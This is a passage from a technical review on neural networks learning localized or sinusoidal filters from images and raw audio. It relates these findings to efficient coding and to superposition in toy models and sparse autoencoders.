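Lufkin and colleagues call φ the amplifier. If X is the value of one pixel in a long-correlation input, then

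φ(a) = average of X erf(X a/√(2(1 − a²)))

The derivation treats w·x as Gaussian once the value of one pixel is known. It also assumes that this value shifts the other pixels' means in proportion but does not affect their covariance. The Gaussian approximation is good while many weights contribute to the response. It fails once a few weights dominate, so the equation can describe how localization begins but not the exact final filter.

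For small a and pixels of unit variance, the amplifier is approximately

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a − k a³/6)

where k is the excess kurtosis of a single pixel. The table gives the amplifier's exact values for three pixel distributions.

| Pixel distribution | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.1) | φ(0.5) | φ(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 1 | −2 | 0.080 | 0.436 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.080 | 0.399 | 0.718 |
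| Laplace | 3 | 0.079 | 0.366 | 0.621 |

Chance may make the weights slightly larger around one pixel, forming a small bump in the filter. If the pixels are Gaussian, a correlation nine times as large gives nine times the upward push on a weight. With two-valued pixels, the push is twelve times as large, so the bump outgrows the rest of the filter. With Laplace pixels, it is less than eight times as large, so the bump spreads out. The other term in the equation is linear in the weights and limits their overall size.

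Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the neuron learns a localized filter if the excess kurtosis of its input pixels is sufficiently negative, and does not if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently positive. Near zero, the sign does not reliably predict whether the filter will be localized, because φ can rise faster than a straight line over part of its range and slower over the rest.

### Three families of data

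They tested this prediction on three families of one-dimensional inputs. The first, the Ising model from the physics of magnets, has pixels that are always 1 or −1 and tend to match their neighbours. The second is Ingrosso and Goldt's, whose excess kurtosis ranges from −2 to 0 depending on the gain. The third starts from correlated Gaussian pixels and reshapes each pixel's distribution, which also allows positive excess kurtosis.

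When a single neuron was trained from 30 random starting points, the IPR was close to 1 if the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and nearly zero if it was positive. The second and third families gave very similar curves, so the result does not depend much on how the data are made. In another test with Ising data, the equation predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs. But an IPR close to 1 means that nearly all the weight is on one pixel, so these filters are spots rather than edge detectors.

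The next table shows results from the third family for networks with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units, and for ICA.

| Excess kurtosis of a pixel | Method | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | network, second layer fixed | sharply localized |
| 3.28 | network, second layer fixed | low-frequency oscillations |
| −1.17 | network, second layer trained | localized in three of four sampled units |
| 3.28 | network, second layer trained | high-frequency oscillations |
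| 7.66 | ICA | localized |

The prediction holds in all four network runs. The two runs with a trained second layer are a less controlled comparison because they also used different activation functions.

### Pixel kurtosis and response kurtosis

ICA produced localized filters from data whose heavy-tailed pixels should prevent a network from learning them. This happened because ICA uses the kurtosis of filter responses, while the condition for the neuron to learn localized filters depends on the kurtosis of single pixels.

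The two are easy to relate if the pixels are independent and all have excess kurtosis k. For a filter of unit length, the formula for mixtures gives

excess kurtosis of the response = k × IPR

If k is −2, the response of a one-pixel filter has an excess kurtosis of −2, and the response of a filter spread evenly over 100 pixels has an excess kurtosis of −0.02. ICA searches for responses that are far from Gaussian in either direction, so it selects the localized filter whether k is positive or negative.

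For a given variance, the neuron's loss is lower when the average magnitude of its response is larger. At unit variance, that average is at most 1, which it reaches for a variable that is always 1 or −1. It is lower for heavy-tailed variables, so the loss favors light tails. When the pixels have light tails, the neuron can preserve them by using few pixels. Mixing many pixels brings the response closer to Gaussian, which lowers the loss when the pixels have heavy tails. Logistic infomax favors heavy-tailed responses instead.

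The formula is only a guide here, because neighbouring pixels in these experiments are correlated, but Ingrosso and Goldt's measurements fit it. The excess kurtosis of their hidden units' responses began near zero and became negative as the filters localized, whereas a search for sparse responses would have increased it.

### Elliptical data give sinusoids

Lufkin and colleagues also considered elliptical distributions, which include models of an image patch as Gaussian noise with varying contrast. Such data can break the assumption that distant pixels are independent, because all the pixels in a patch share the same contrast, but the loss can still be calculated exactly.

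In elliptical data, the responses of all filters have the same distribution except for their scale. The average magnitude of each filter's response is therefore the same constant c times its standard deviation, √(w·Σ_1 w). Apart from c, the loss depends only on the two covariance matrices. Heavier tails reduce c, which changes the size of the learned weights but not their shape.

Because of translation invariance, we can follow each spatial frequency separately. Let λ_0 and λ_1 be the variances of a grating of some frequency in the short-correlation and long-correlation classes. When learning stops, either the filter does not contain that frequency or

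(λ_0 + λ_1)/λ_1 = c/√(w·Σ_1 w)

The left side normally varies with frequency but the right side does not, so only one frequency can satisfy the equation. The filter is therefore a sinusoid that fills the input.

Simulations with three elliptical distributions agreed. In one, the data followed a 40-dimensional Student-t distribution, which gives every filter response infinite kurtosis. The neuron still learned a single broad sinusoid, with a fitting error of about 10%, so heavy-tailed responses are not enough to produce localized filters. In the other two simulations, the data were concentrated on or near the surface of an ellipsoid, and the fitting errors were about 4%.

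### Real photographs

The distribution of small whitened photograph patches is close to elliptical, but not exactly, and the proof does not cover small departures. Earlier measurements suggest that these departures would tend to push a neuron with this loss away from the edge filters. Eichhorn and colleagues' fits to whitened grey patches imply an average response magnitude, at unit variance, of about 0.67 for ICA filters and 0.71 for random ones.

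AlexNet learned edge filters, but its first-layer responses became more heavy-tailed during training, so it probably did not find the filters by this mechanism. Its filters also cover only 11 by 11 pixels, a region too small for pixels on opposite sides to be nearly independent.

The kurtosis of pixel values in photographs depends on preprocessing. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports that pixel values in about 4,000 of van Hateren's photographs have longer tails than a Gaussian. Ordinary image files cut off such tails by limiting brightness to a fixed range, which can make the excess kurtosis negative. Subtracting the local average brightness changes the distribution again, because almost any filter whose weights sum to zero gives heavy-tailed responses (*Statistics of Deep Generated Images*, 2017). The same photograph could therefore meet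 the condition for localized filters in one format and fail it in another.

Fully connected networks trained to classify photographs do not normally develop localized filters. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that earlier researchers had to add special penalties or delete weights to get them. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, deleted the smallest 30% of its weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. After ten rounds, about 3% of the weights remained, and in many hidden units they formed compact clusters. When the network was trained on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance, the remaining weights were scattered.

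This result shows that higher-order statistics matter for real images too, but not which ones, because the Gaussian copies lack both the edges and the contrast variation of photographs. A sharper control would use elliptical images with the same covariance and contrast variation as photographs. If Lufkin and colleagues' result carries over to pruned networks, these images would not produce localized filters either. Redman and colleagues also found that the kurtosis of the hidden units' responses rose almost steadily over the rounds of deletion. In Ingrosso and Goldt's networks, it fell as the filters localized, so pruning probably produces localized filters by a different mechanism.

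Even convolutional networks trained on photographs can learn sinusoids. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) trained networks with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, averaging each filter's output over the whole image. They used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. When the copies were different crops of the same size, the filters became sinusoids on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and artificial noise. The filters became much more localized when the copies combined mirror reflections, crops of varying size and shape, and stronger colour changes. Since the photographs were the same, localization depends on the task as well as on the images.

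### Orientation, scale, colour and occlusion

Lufkin and colleagues found no preference for orientation in their networks' filters, and acknowledge this as a limitation. A one-dimensional input cannot have orientation, but Ingrosso and Goldt's two-dimensional images contain sharp edges in many directions. So a network can learn localized filters from images with edges without learning edge detectors. Lufkin and colleagues suggest adding noise, because an earlier efficient-coding model linked noise to orientation selectivity.

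The artificial inputs also have one correlation length per class, whereas the 1/f spectrum of photographs reflects structure at all scales. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied how the spectrum affects learning. They trained a fully connected network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training the swap made little difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later the swap hurt performance because the network had begun to use phases, which carry the information about edges.

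Ricci and colleagues also created two classes of input with the same covariance that differ only in the phase of one frequency. With a flat spectrum, ordinary stochastic gradient descent again needs about N³ samples to tell the classes apart, where N is the input dimension. With a steeply falling spectrum, they conjecture that the number grows only slightly faster than N, provided the altered frequency is one of the strong ones. Experiments on textures and ImageNet support this idea. Setting all amplitudes to 1 slowed learning considerably. Learning was faster when all images shared a realistic spectrum instead of a flat one, even though the amplitudes no longer helped to distinguish the classes. Inputs with a single correlation length may therefore give a poor estimate of how much data a network needs to learn localized filters from photographs.

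The artificial inputs also lack colour. When Torralba and Weiss trained on colour photographs with simple alterations, each filter was a sinusoid in only one of three uncorrelated channels: grey, red against green, or blue against yellow. Pairwise correlations can explain both the sinusoids and the separation of colours.

The three families also lack objects that hide one another. Occlusion produces sharp edges, but the heavy tails measured in photographs also depend on the camera. According to *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010), differences between nearby points in dead leaves images are heavy-tailed but do not closely match those in photographs. The paper notes that a real pixel averages light over a small area, which can contain details too fine to resolve. When Torralba and Weiss included dead leaves images in their contrastive experiments with equal-sized crops,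 the filters were again sinusoids.

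## Filters learned by networks from raw sound

Efficient coding makes a more specific prediction for sound than for photographs. Filters learned from the speech of many talkers should start abruptly and fade slowly, and their bandwidth should increase with center frequency, but less than proportionally. Training a network on raw waveforms can test this prediction only if the network doesn't start with such filters.

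### Reading a waveform filter

At 16,000 samples per second, a 25-millisecond filter has 400 weights. The first convolutional layer slides these weights along the waveform a fixed number of samples at a time (the stride), so a single filter can respond to a click whenever it occurs, much like one of Smith and Lewicki's kernels.

The Fourier transform of the weights gives the filter's response to a pure tone of each frequency f:

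W(f) = w_1 e^(−2πif/r) + w_2 e^(−4πif/r) + w_3 e^(−6πif/r) + …

where r is the sampling rate. The centre frequency is the f at which the magnitude of W(f) peaks. Engineers usually measure the bandwidth between the two points where the power has halved, a drop of 3 decibels, whereas physiologists' Q10 uses a drop of 10 decibels. For a Gaussian response, the second bandwidth is 1.8 times the first, so sharpness values from the two fields need converting before anyone compares them.

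The magnitude of W(f) cannot show whether a filter has a sharp attack, because reversing the weights in time changes only the phase.

Most studies compare learned filters with the mel scale, a frequency scale on which equal steps sound equally large to listeners. A common formula is

mel(f) = 2595 log_10(1 + f/700)

If filters are equally spaced on the mel scale between 0 and 8,000 Hz, about 35% of them lie below 1,000 Hz, compared with 12.5% for equal spacing in hertz. Standard mel filters also widen in proportion to their center frequency plus 700 Hz, so their sharpness roughly triples between 250 and 4,000 Hz. Over the same range, sharpness less than doubles in the cochlear model described earlier and increases sixteenfold in a Fourier code. A filterbank can therefore follow the mel scale closely but match the cochlea only loosely.

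### Early networks for speech and music

Hoshen, Weiss and Wilson (2015), in *Speech Acoustic Modeling from Raw Multichannel Waveforms*, trained a speech recognizer on about 400 hours of voice searches by thousands of people, with simulated noise and echoes. The recognizer's first layer had 40 filters of 25 milliseconds, whose weights could take any value. They initialized the filters with random noise in one run and with gammatones spaced on the mel scale in another. Both runs produced similar filters. Most were band-pass filters, their bandwidths grew with centre frequency, and their spacing was uneven in hertz but did not exactly match the mel scale.

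On clean speech, the network's word error rate was 27.2% when it learned its filters from a random start and 27.1% when it learned them from a gammatone start. Both rates were lower than the 28.8% with fixed gammatones but higher than the 25.6% with standard, hand-designed mel features.

The network's design may have helped produce the auditory spacing. Hoshen and colleagues copied the steps of a mel filterbank, including its window length and its logarithm, and let the network learn only the weights. The task shaped the filters too. When the network received sound from two microphones, with the noise always 30 degrees to one side, it learned filters that cancelled sound from that direction. The word error rate was 37.5% with the noise in its usual place and 52.0% when it came from varied directions. An efficient code for the whole recording would have to represent the noise instead of cancelling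 it.

Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, matched the accuracy of mel features by training a larger network on over 2,000 hours of speech. The frequencies of their learned filters also resembled an auditory scale, but they had initialized the filters from a hand-designed filterbank, so the resemblance is much less informative.

In *End-to-end learning for music audio*, Dieleman and Schrauwen (2014) found that networks could learn to decompose raw music recordings into frequencies, though they did no better than networks given spectrograms. The sorted dominant frequencies of the learned filters again roughly followed an auditory scale. In *Learning Features of Music from Scratch*, networks trained to predict the notes in a recording also learned frequency-selective filters. *Learning Environmental Sounds with End-to-End Convolutional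 Neural Network* describes a network that was trained on environmental sounds and had a frequency response like that of human hearing.

This uniformity need not conflict with efficient coding, which predicts different filters for different classes of sound. The predicted differences are mainly in sharpness, while these comparisons concern the filters' centre frequencies. Two filterbanks can have identical centre frequencies even if one consists of long, narrowband filters and the other of brief, broadband ones.

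### Filters with a built-in shape

Later designers often fixed the shape of the filters and let training adjust only a few numbers. In SincNet, each filter passes the frequencies between f_1 and f_2 and blocks the rest:

h(n) = 2f_2 sinc(2πf_2 n) − 2f_1 sinc(2πf_1 n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

LEAF, short for "learnable audio frontend", uses Gabor filters with a centre frequency η and a duration σ:

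φ(t) = e^(2πiηt) e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π) σ)

Both designs describe each filter with two numbers instead of about 400 weights. LEAF can only learn Gabor filters, so finding them there is not evidence about sound. The envelopes in both formulas are also symmetric in time, so neither design can learn filters with the sharp attack and slow decay that Smith and Lewicki found.

Training could still move the centre frequencies and bandwidths. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) measured how far in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*. They started LEAF with 40 filters spaced evenly in hertz, on the mel scale, on the Bark scale (another scale based on hearing), or at random, and trained it on two separate tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 species of bird. For each filter, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between its initial and final frequency responses, which is 0 if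 the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

| Starting filters | Mean movement, speech | Speech score (F1) | Mean movement, birds | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even in hertz | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

On speech, each filterbank ended close to where it began. The filters moved more on birdsong, but the overall layout changed noticeably only from the random start, which drifted towards even spacing. Testing only the mel start on speech could therefore have suggested that speech favours mel-like filters, even though evenly spaced filters also stayed close to their start and scored slightly better.

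The first three speech results have nearly equal scores, so the filters there may stay put because several layouts suit the task equally well. That does not explain the fourth result, where the random start scored much worse and still did not reach a better layout. Anderson and colleagues therefore blame the optimization, but they leave the exact cause open. Part of the cause is probably that a narrow Gabor filter at 1,000 Hz passes almost nothing at 3,000 Hz, so its gradient gives hardly any information about whether 3,000 Hz would be useful. A filter made of random weights responds a little to every frequency, and training can strengthen its response to any of them.

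*Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* reports that filters moved more during training. SincNet started from the mel scale or one of three other scales based on hearing, and its narrow filters tended to end near the mel scale. When training started from the Greenwood scale, which follows positions along the cochlea, the centre frequencies ended closer to the mel scale (mean distance 0.0037) than to the Greenwood scale (0.0116), which is evidence that training moves filters towards the mel scale.

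However, the analysis left out the wide filters that also emerged, and all four starting scales already concentrated their filters at low frequencies. The scales that started least like mel also ended furthest from it, so the starting point affected the result. The wide filters were useful, as adding 16 fixed wide filters to 30 fixed narrow ones lowered the phone error rate from 18.0% to 17.7%.

The filters a network learns also depend on whether it trains with labels. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, trained SincNet and LEAF on AudioSet, a large and varied collection of sound clips. The filters stayed close to their starting scale when the networks learned to predict labels. When the networks instead learned to recognize that two segments came from the same clip, LEAF's filters moved much further from the mel scale, and randomly initialized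 filters ended up almost evenly spaced in hertz.

The even spacing is weaker evidence against auditory scales than it looks, because one of the random schemes drew frequencies uniformly, and uniform random numbers already lie close to a straight line when sorted. SincNet's final frequencies largely overlapped with its initial ones. LEAF's movement away from mel is more informative, because its initial frequencies cannot explain it. But in a test on spoken commands, LEAF scored 75.0% when it started from mel spacing and 76.1% when it started from uniform spacing, a difference well within the variation between runs.

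### Long filters that start as noise

The best tests use filters with free weights and random starting values. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) describes a front end with 150 such filters, each 10 milliseconds long, trained on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of recorded audiobooks. Many of the filters became band-pass filters with wider bands at higher frequencies, resembling a gammatone filterbank. Several others had no clear band.

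To see which filters mattered, they ranked them by selectivity, measured as the ratio of peak to average response, and set some to zero. Removing the 20 least selective filters changed the word error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while removing five of the most selective clearly increased it. The broad filters in this network, unlike those in the SincNet experiment, seem to be by-products of training.

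This front end still had a layout modelled on gammatone features. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) removed most of that influence by following the first layer with a generic stack of small two-dimensional convolutions. The first-layer filters, now 16 milliseconds long, again started as noise and came to resemble gammatones. Runs of adjacent filters also came to have neighbouring frequencies, probably because each small convolution combines only adjacent channels.

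Initialization cannot explain these results, and the architecture is less likely to explain those of the 2025 experiment. But recognition accuracy hardly depended on the filters. On the harder test recordings, the word error rate was 5.9% with filters learned from a random start, with fixed gammatones, and with an ordinary Fourier analysis, whose bands all have the same width. Training leads to gammatone-like filters even though recognition is equally accurate with a Fourier code. This fits efficient coding, but under He and colleagues' whitening argument, the falling power spectrum of speech might also produce the widening bands.

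### The front end of wav2vec 2.0

Some widely used speech models have first-layer filters that are too short for this test. The model wav2vec 2.0 learns from unlabelled speech by identifying hidden stretches of a recording from their surroundings. The first of its seven convolutional layers has 512 filters, each only ten samples long. HuBERT, which learns to predict labels for the hidden stretches, has convolutional layers with the same layout.

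Ten samples last 0.6 milliseconds, so a filter that long can't have a bandwidth much less than 1,600 Hz. In the cochlear model, a filter centred on 250 Hz has a bandwidth of about 50 Hz, which no training data or objective could produce in this layer. The table compares the four front ends that started from random weights.

| Front end | Filter length | Approximate minimum bandwidth | Filters after training |
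|---|---|---|---|
| Hoshen and colleagues | 25 ms | 40 Hz | uneven spacing, wider at high frequencies |
| Supervised front end from 2023 | 10 ms | 100 Hz | mostly like gammatones |
| Two-dimensional front end from 2025 | 16 ms | 63 Hz | like gammatones |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.6 ms | 1,600 Hz | broad, roughly even spacing |

In 2023, Vieting and colleagues found that about 14% of the wav2vec 2.0 filters respond most strongly at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency the recordings can contain. Filters from unsupervised training looked very similar to those from supervised speech recognition. Filter length seems to matter more than the training objective in this layer.

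Later layers can combine these short filters into longer ones, and each output of the full front end depends on 25 milliseconds of sound. Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, fed the whole front end pure tones from 10 Hz to 8,000 Hz and measured the distance between the outputs for neighbouring tones. The distances were about equal across the range, which implies a scale that is even in hertz, unlike mel or Bark. In a similar test, Vieting and colleagues found that the frequencies preferred by the output channels were less evenly spaced. The two findings can both be true, since Choi and Yeo compared whole outputs while Vieting and colleagues examined individual channels.

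*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) reports correlations above 0.75 between standard filterbank features and some layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 models, from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. The method finds the best-matching linear combinations of the two sets of variables. The correlations therefore show that these layers contain filterbank-like information, but they would be the same if the channels were thoroughly mixed.

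### Sparse autoencoders on audio models

Since 2025, researchers have also looked for sparse features deeper in audio models. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on all twelve encoder layers of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features for 768 dimensions, of which an average of 50 features were active at a time.

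An average feature is thus active 0.8% of the time, but the researchers chose this figure, so it does not measure how sparse the models' features are. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but left it out because its features were not sparse enough. This suggests that sparseness varies between audio networks. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to compressed audio and relates the features to acoustic concepts, but notes that audio is dense and that features are hard to label automatically.

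Aparin and colleagues tested whether the features were reproducible by training each autoencoder again from a different random start. They counted a feature as recurring if some feature in the second set was active on nearly the same inputs.

| HuBERT layer | Features that recur after retraining | Features with a match in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 1.1% |
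| 10 | 70% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 51% | 2.9% |

The headline figure of over 50% applies to the late layers. Few features recur in the first layer, which is closest to the sound. Almost no features match between the two models, which also counts against the idea that both have recovered the same set of causes from natural sound, although differences in training data and task could explain the mismatch.

Many features are easy to interpret. Some activate at the start or end of speech, and others during laughter or sneezing. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. Aparin and colleagues assigned phonemes to features and found that at least one active feature had the correct phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This is a lenient test, because dozens of features can be active in a frame and only one has to be right.

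Other tests suggest that a concept is usually spread over many features. Removing almost all ability to recognize the spoken letter "A" required deleting 1,152 features, or 19% of the total. Recognition of the other vowels held up until over 27% had been deleted, so the features for different vowels are at least partly separate. Erasing a speaker's accent required deleting about 2,000 features.

Adjusting the features can also change what the model does. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Adjusting 100 features lowered the rate of these false detections from 37% to 11% and raised the word error rate on real speech from 5.1% to 5.5%. A stronger adjustment nearly eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

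None of this tests the prediction about waveform filters, because the autoencoders describe layers after the convolutions, and Whisper receives mel spectrograms instead of waveforms.

### The experiment that is still missing

Lewicki's strongest evidence was that ICA filters differed in sharpness between classes of sound. None of these network studies repeats that comparison with a single architecture. Researchers could do so by training the same network separately on speech, animal vocalizations and brief environmental sounds, using the same task each time and no phoneme labels. The filters should be unconstrained, at least 10 milliseconds long and initialized as noise. Efficient coding predicts that sharpness will rise steeply with frequency for vocalizations, moderately for speech, and hardly at all for the brief sounds.

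If all three networks learned the same filters, the architecture or the task would be a better explanation than the statistics of the sounds. If the filters differed as predicted, training the networks on Gaussian noise with the power spectrum of each class could show whether the spectrum alone was responsible. Running ICA on the same recordings would give each network its own reference, instead of filters from a cat's auditory nerve. Researchers would also need to check the filters' waveforms for a sharp attack and slow decay, which the published frequency plots cannot show.

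## What image and sound statistics imply for superposition

The best-known model of superposition assumes that features are active rarely and independently of one another. The statistics of images and sounds give some support to the first assumption but count against the second.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied whether a small network could squeeze a list of n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover the list. The features are synthetic. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network computes

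h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a list of learned offsets called biases. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x', giving more weight to the more important features.

Without the ReLU, the best network stores only the m most important features, much as PCA keeps only the largest components. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on S. In an example with five features and two dimensions, when features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger test with 30 dimensions and 400 features of equal importance, the number stored stayed close to two per dimension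 over a wide range of S.

Storing two features in one dimension shows why opposite directions work. Let both features be equally important and active with probability p. With weights of 1 and −1 and no biases, the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU removes the negative copy. If both are active, the output for the smaller one is zero and the output for the larger one is too small, giving an average loss of 1/3. Independent features are both active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3. Storing one feature and always guessing the mean of the other gives a loss equal to the variance of the missing feature, p/3 − p²/4. Opposite directions are therefore better whenever p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity in this experiment and found that the best arrangement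 changed abruptly.

The result changes if one switch turns on both features, even though each is exactly as rare as before.

| Use of the single dimension | Loss, independent features | Loss, one shared switch |
|---|---|---|
| Store only the first feature | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Opposite directions | p²/3 | p/3 |
| Same direction | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 |

When two features share a switch, giving them opposite directions is the worst choice, however rarely they are active. The best choice is to give both the same direction and store their average. At p = 0.02, the lowest possible loss is about 0.0001 for independent features and 0.0017 for features that share a switch.

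Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they made features correlated in their toy networks. Features that always switched on together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With three such pairs in two dimensions, all six features kept separate directions when they were active less than about 5% of the time. When they were active 25% to 50% of the time, each pair merged into a single direction.

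### The evidence cited for rare features

The paper argues briefly that many features are rare, noting that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King or music. It cites an earlier interpretability paper for each of these observations. It also refers to classical work on vision, such as the section "Why Sparseness?" in Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete sparse coding. It does not measure how often any feature occurs, and claims only that many features seem to be sparse.

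The classical work gives weaker support than the citation suggests. Edge filters have heavy-tailed responses to photographs, but those responses are almost never exactly zero, so how often a filter counts as active depends on the chosen threshold. A Laplace variable is more than two standard deviations above its mean 3.0% of the time, and a Gaussian 2.3% of the time. A ReLU with that threshold would output zero about 97% of the time for either distribution. The two differ clearly only at higher thresholds. At four standard deviations, the figures are 0.17% and 0.003%. Network units that usually output zero are therefore poor evidence that the signal itself is sparse.

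Edges are also among the most common things in a photograph. Dogs' heads must be much rarer, but measurements of small patches cannot show how rare they are or what tends to appear with them.

Elhage and colleagues expected many real features to be correlated, and regarded their experiments on correlated features as a first step. But their main results come from experiments on independent features, and the usual argument that rarity keeps interference low also assumes independence.

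### Interference in bursts

Prieto and colleagues write the input to the ReLU for feature i as

|w_i|² f_i + the sum over other features j of (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i

where f_i is the value of the feature and w_i is its direction. The sum in the middle is the interference.

If 512 features have random unit-length directions in 64 dimensions, the dot product of any two directions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/64. If each feature is active on 2% of patches, with a strength of 1, then an average of 511 × 0.02 = 10.2 other features are active on a patch. The interference from them has a variance of about 10.2/64 = 0.16, and so a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with a signal of 1.

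Now suppose that half the patches are blank and each feature is active on 4% of the other half. Each feature is still active on 2% of patches overall, and the average variance of the interference is still 0.16, but the variance is zero on the blank patches and 0.32 on the others. If the interference is roughly Gaussian on the patches that aren't blank, it exceeds 1, the strength of a real feature, on 0.6% of all patches when activity is even and on 1.9% when it is uneven. In the extreme case, all 512 features are active together on 2% of patches and the rest are blank. The average variance is still 0.16, but the variance on the active patches is 8.

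Interference thus comes in bursts and is worst on busy patches, where the network has the most to represent. A fixed negative bias strong enough to suppress false readings on these patches also weakens real features on quiet ones.

Shared contrast does not always have this effect. If higher contrast only strengthens the features that are already active, the signal and the interference grow by the same factor, and dividing by the contrast restores both. In the example, however, busy patches contain more active features. Dividing by the length of the activation vector does not help because it shrinks the signal as much as the interference. Photographs probably have both kinds of variation, since a patch of foliage has more edges and stronger ones than a patch of sky.

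Dependence between features can also reduce interference if the directions are well chosen. Divide the 512 features into eight groups of 64, and suppose that each patch activates only one group and that each feature in that group is active with probability 16%. Every feature is again active on 2% of patches. The 64 features in a group can all be at right angles in 64 dimensions, so features that are active together do not interfere. Only the features in the seven inactive groups receive interference, with a variance of 0.16. A network trained on both speech and birdsong might use such an arrangement, with one set of directions for each class of sound. Elhage and colleagues observed a small version of this arrangement. With two linked sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly at right angles.

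### Correlated features

When features are correlated, a network can use the interference between them instead of removing it with a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues compare the two approaches. Removing interference requires every stored feature to have a direction of about unit length, so the sum of the squared weights grows with the number of features. A network that uses interference projects the data onto the m directions of greatest variance, as PCA does, and partly reconstructs each feature from the features it correlates with. Its squared weights add up to only m. Small hidden layers and penalties on large weights therefore favour using interference.

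Their experiments agree with this. For 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, a ReLU network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and arranged the features in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. Networks that compressed a vocabulary of 10,000 words into 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning. This grouping was weaker with 800 dimensions unless training penalized large weights.

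Shared contrast does not help a network in this way if its features can be positive or negative. ICA outputs are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix has no dominant directions that a projection could exploit. A strong response in one filter does not predict the sign of another's, so adding the first to the estimate of the second helps as often as it hurts. But if a ReLU has split each output into a positive feature and a negative one, these features can't cancel, and shared contrast makes many of them positively correlated. Whether a photograph produces useful correlations could therefore depend on the layer.

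Correlations also make the arrangement of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten networks trained under each of several conditions. It measures the angle between every pair of class directions in each network, then correlates these angles across networks. A correlation of 1 means that the same classes overlap in every network.

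| Correlations in the input | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Between pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Among all classes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If this holds for large vision models, the statistics of photographs would largely determine which features interfere with each other. If features were uncorrelated, which ones overlap would depend mostly on chance during training.

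A network in superposition may store only some of the features in its data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the toy model with equally important features, and calls representation "partial" if the network stores more features than its m hidden dimensions but not all n, and "full" if it stores all n. Whether representation is partial or full depends on the data and on the width of the hidden layer. So even if natural signals contain many rare features, we cannot infer from that how many of them a given network keeps.

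### Sparse coding in one pass

To look for features in superposition, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations. It computes

s = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d s + b_d

where x is now a vector of activations and x̂ is its reconstruction. The columns of W_d play the role of basis functions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, as in sparse coding, or allows only a fixed number of units to be active. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for each input, whereas the encoder of a sparse autoencoder calculates them in a single step. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) describes a design in between, in which an encoder learns to predict the coefficients that an iterative search has found.

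A single step is much faster, but it cannot always give the right answer. One example is the two-pixel patches from the account of sparse coding, with basis functions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) and brightness that is zero or positive. The sparsest description gives the third function a coefficient of 1.41 times the smaller pixel value, and the first or second function accounts for the rest. No single ReLU unit can calculate the smaller of two numbers. To output zero whenever one pixel is dark, however bright the other is, the unit would need a bias and weights that are all zero or negative. But then it would also output zero for the patch (1, 1), where its output should be positive.

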